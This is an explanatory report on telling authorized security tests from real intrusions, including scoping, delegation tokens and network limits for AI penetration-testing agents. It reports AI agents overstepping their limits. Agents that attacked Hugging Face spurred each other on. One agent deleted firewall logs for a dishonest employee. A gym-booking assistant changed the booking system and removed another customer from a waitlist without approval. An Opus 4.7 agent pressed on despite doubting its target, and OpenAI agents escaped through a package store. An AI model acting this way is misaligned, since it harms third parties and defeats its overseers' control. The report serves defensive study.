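An intruder who has taken over the tester's laptop can pass far more of the checks. If he keeps to the listed servers, his first seven steps match the rules. The monitor can stop him at step 8 if he sends the archive to his own server. But if he can also read files on the rented server, he can send the archive there instead, and all eight steps match.

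The tester's activity log may also fail to expose an attacker who is using her laptop. If a program on the laptop records every command automatically, it will record his commands along with hers. An analyst would have to ask her whether she ran the command logged at 14:10.

### Asking by telephone

In July 2025, Eye Security's analysts phoned a customer about an apparent password theft, which turned out to be a scheduled test. They called before isolating any machines because isolation could have interrupted the customer's business if the activity was legitimate.

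If nobody had answered, or the customer had been unable to verify the activity, the company's incident responders would have started work immediately. This default is sensible because an intruder would otherwise benefit whenever the customer missed a call. It matters most at night, when customers are least likely to pick up.

Deciding whether an action is authorized requires knowing whether a test is under way, whether the testers took the action, and whether the rules allow it. The customer's security manager can probably confirm the test and look up the rules, but may have to ask the testers whether they took the action. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders traced a scan to one of the company's own exercises and let it continue without establishing whether the rules allowed it.

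Finding the right person to contact can take longer than talking to them. In *6 things to do before you bring in a red team*, Expel, a company that monitors customers' networks, advises security teams to learn in advance whom to contact about infrastructure and service accounts. It warns that a team without much practice may shut something down without considering what the business needs. In *six things to do first before taking on a red team*, Expel also recommends planning for the time between detecting a red team and recognizing that it is authorized. Customers of an outside monitoring firm should ask beforehand how the firm handles that period.

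### Secret tests

If analysts can look up every authorized test, a company can't learn how they would respond to a real attack, because they may close the alert as soon as they find the record of the test. If they can't look up tests, they may disconnect a bank's payment servers to stop a test that the bank ordered.

TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank (ECB) framework for testing banks, gives the record only to the control team. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), the authorities may refuse to certify the test if the bank improperly tells its defenders about it.

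The control team has to be small enough to keep the test secret and senior enough to stop a serious mistake. Its leader has direct access to top management and a deputy who must be available at all times. A senior executive usually joins to settle difficult decisions, and an outside supplier can have a member if the test may reach systems it runs for the bank. Because the control team's members usually aren't on the defending team, they must arrange to hear what the defenders are doing.

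When the defenders detect the red team, the control team normally lets them respond as they would to a criminal. It intervenes if the response would cause unwanted damage to the business or bring in outsiders who shouldn't be involved. For example, the ECB describes defenders who are about to shut down critical servers, notify the bank's supervisor or file a police report. The control team's leader should then pause the test and reveal as little as possible, so that the test can resume.

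The control team can compare the defenders' reports with a written plan. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) requires the plan to describe the attack steps and techniques the testers intend to use. If the defenders find something outside the plan, the control team can ask the testers about it without telling the defenders why. If the testers didn't do it, the defenders should keep investigating, because they may have found a real intruder.

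This is a good solution for a large bank, though it takes a lot of staff time. The ECB expects the leader to spend 10 to 30 hours a week on the test during the 14 to 15 weeks of the red-team phase, or 140 to 450 hours in total. It also depends heavily on a few people. A dishonest member could tell colleagues to ignore an alert about his own theft, and they would have little chance to check his story. Confidentiality agreements protect the secret but don't address this risk. Having two members confirm each intervention would reduce it.

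After the test, the defenders write a report that puts their own actions and the red team's on a single timeline. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) also calls for a list of anything the testers left behind, with where and when the defenders found it. The defenders might then learn that an unexplained program on a server did not come from the red team, though possibly a few months late.

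### A real intrusion during the test

An allowlist specifies which activity a monitor should let through without an alert. Companies often use one during a penetration test to spare their analysts hundreds of predictable alarms, but a broad allowlist can also hide an intruder who breaks in during the test.

Suppose a company ignores all credential-theft alerts during a two-week test. If an intrusion lasts three days and is equally likely to start on any day of the year, the chance that it overlaps with the test is about (14 + 3) ÷ 365, or 5%. With four such tests a year, the chance is about 19%. Some companies hire testers to work continuously, and under this policy they would ignore these alerts all year.

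The danger of an allowlist depends on which alerts it suppresses. An exception for every credential-theft alert covers anyone who steals a password anywhere on the network. An exception for the tester's source address covers only traffic from that address, but this would include an attack she made on a payroll database excluded from the test. A narrower exception applies only when the account, address, server, technique and time all match the rules of the test. It would still cover an intruder on her laptop, but only while he stayed within her authorized scope.

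Keeping the alerts on and attaching the authorization record to each one is safer than using a broad allowlist. Suppose a test produces 300 alerts, and software matches 280 of them to commands in the testers' log by host and time. Analysts can then focus on the other 20. Most may come from actions the testers forgot to log, and one call to the testing firm could settle those. If the firm can't explain two of them, the allowlist would have hidden both.

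### Stated scope for AI agents

AI agents need the same records, but a company can write them before a task begins and have ordinary software enforce part of them. In the task instructions, the company should list the systems the agent may attack, prohibit the rest, and explain what to do if the target disappears. In Anthropic's replays, the agent stopped every time an operator's note forbade access.

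A list won't cover every case, though. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers incidents in which agents take significant actions nobody instructed them to take and breach the operator's "explicit or implicit" limits. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) An agent that attacks a stranger's server can therefore cause such an incident even if the server isn't on a list of forbidden targets.

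Written limits also work only if the model follows them. *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, covers tests in which agents have network access or reduced safeguards. It cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and recommends limited permissions, credentials that operators can quickly revoke, and emergency shutdown procedures that they have tried.

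#### Delegation that others can check

Another weakness of a prompt is that the system the agent contacts can't see it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential that the agent would present to the services it uses. A service could check that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, standards that let people log on through another service or give an application limited access to an account.

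One of their examples is an agent that buys a flight. Its user could put a credit card number in the prompt and ask it to stay within a budget, but a mistake or a malicious web page might make it overspend. The user could instead authorize the agent at a booking site that stores the card and enforces a spending limit. Similarly, a client's servers could accept a penetration-testing agent's credential only for the agreed systems and dates.

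Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents, so the permission must not grow along the way. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such designs, describes a system called CAPMAS that uses Macaroons. These are access tokens to which any holder can add restrictions, but from which no holder can remove them. If P₀ is the original permission and each later agent adds a restriction, the permission that remains is

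Pₙ = P₀ ∩ R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

The symbol ∩ means that an action must satisfy every term. If the client permits scans of six servers until Friday, and the first agent limits its helper to server C until Tuesday, the helper can scan only server C and only until Tuesday, even if it asks a third agent to restore the Friday deadline.

In principle, these rules would have made one exchange in the Hugging Face attack harmless. An agent went ahead because another agent posted "GO", but under these rules the message would have given it no permission, since neither agent had any for Hugging Face's systems. However, the attackers also used exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws, and a token doesn't stop an agent that can bypass the program that checks it.

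The tokens also cannot correct a bad starting permission. In some designs, an AI model chooses the initial scope from a description of the task. If it selects all the company's servers when the client meant only six, the tokens will stop later agents from adding a supplier's servers, but not from testing the company's other servers.

#### Keys that fit one task

In the designs the survey covers, an agent may not need to hold a service's password. MiniScope, for example, places an intermediary between the agent and the service. The intermediary keeps the credential, checks each request against what the user has granted for that session, and passes on only those that match. Someone who takes over the agent therefore can't steal a reusable password from it.

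In its security controls, ASD's ACSC (2026) also recommends that programs prefer short-lived credentials to permanent ones and not share credentials between testing and production systems. This separation helps contain mistakes, because a key that an agent finds in a test environment won't work in production.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by ASD's ACSC and five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes how these arrangements fail. Some systems check an agent's permissions only when it starts, so an intruder can exploit an authorization that is no longer valid. In another example, a company gives an agent wide access so that it can install security updates. A dishonest employee asks it to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes this evidence because its permissions allow it, although the employee has no right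 to order the deletion.

In that case the record is genuine and current but too broad, and checking it would not reveal the theft or sabotage that the missing logs would have shown. The agencies warn that actions taken under a trusted agent's identity can produce logs that look legitimate. They recommend keeping a register of known agents, refusing any key that isn't on it, and giving every delegation an expiry time and a recorded chain of approvals.

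Another design in the survey, Bounded Agents, keeps the history of a session and rejects combinations of actions that its rules prohibit, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing a supplier. It can reject only combinations that someone thought of in advance. VERA, a system for withdrawing permissions, lets an agent keep working as long as one valid chain of authorization remains. This is convenient when two departments share an agent, but a security team that cancels one department's permission could wrongly believe it has stopped the agent.

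#### Stopping to ask, and limits that need no judgment

In August 2026, a customer of an Australian gym had an AI assistant book classes. Technology Decisions' *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) relays an ABC News report that the assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and couldn't undo the removal. The user could have stopped the assistant if it had asked first, but only the gym had the authority to approve these actions.

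*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. It suggests requiring approval from several agents for moderate risks, and from a person as well for high risks. ASD's ACSC and its partners are right to reserve human approval for the most important decisions, since somebody who approves a hundred requests a day will soon stop reading them. Approval by several agents is less reassuring, because agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake, and agents may encourage each other, as those that attacked Hugging Face did.

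An agent also won't ask unless it recognizes that it is uncertain. Opus 4.7 estimated a 25% chance that its target was an unrelated company and carried on. Network limits don't depend on the agent's judgment. A firewall that permits connections to only six addresses will block an attack on a seventh, whether the agent considers it real, simulated or authorized.

The six permitted addresses can still be a weakness. OpenAI allowed its agents to reach an internal package store, and they found a way out through it. Organizers can reduce this risk by installing the tools before the exercise and closing the connection. This makes the exercise somewhat less realistic, because a human attacker would download tools as needed, but organizers don't have to rely on a model to decide which downloads are harmless.

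*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that US guidance similarly warns developers against relying only on AI systems to watch and restrain other AI systems. METR's president had told Congress that the leading companies rely almost entirely on AI for this, because people can't read all the records. The guidance also recommends letting AI systems attack these controls only where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems.

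### The cost of blocking, delaying and asking

A monitor that finds no matching record can isolate the machine, pause the connection while somebody checks, or let the activity continue while asking whether it is authorized. The best choice depends on how likely an intrusion is and how much damage it could do before an answer arrives.

Suppose there is a 17% chance that somebody collecting passwords is an intruder, as in the earlier example. A completed intrusion would cost the company $400,000. Isolating a file server needlessly would cost $20,000, and pausing one legitimate connection for fifteen minutes would cost $500. A call takes fifteen minutes and costs $50, and an intruder has a 5% chance of finishing in that time. For simplicity, assume that the call gives the right answer and that isolating the server or pausing the connection stops the intruder.

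| Response | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 17% × $400,000 | $68,000 |
| Isolate the server | 83% × $20,000 | $16,600 |
| Ask while the activity continues | $50 + 17% × 5% × $400,000 | $3,450 |
| Pause the connection and ask | $50 + 83% × $500 | $465 |

With these invented figures, pausing the activity and asking is by far the best response. Eye Security's analysts asked while the activity continued, which was still far better than isolating servers during what turned out to be an authorized test. Pausing isn't always possible, because an intruder may have several connections, and cutting one could alert him and make him hurry.

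Faster attacks raise the cost of asking while the intruder keeps working. ASD's ACSC's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) warns that attackers may use AI to develop exploits within hours and to target many victims at once. If the intruder's chance of finishing during the call rises from 5% to 50%, asking while he works costs about $34,000, twice as much as isolating the server. The two responses cost the same when that chance is about 24%.

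Companies can prepare for this by deciding in advance who may disconnect what. CISA recommends designating people to carry out containment actions the organization has already approved and tested. An analyst who may suspend one account for fifteen minutes doesn't have to find an executive at 3am. If the call goes unanswered, she can extend the suspension, but in this example, suspending the account for about ten hours would cost as much as isolating the server.
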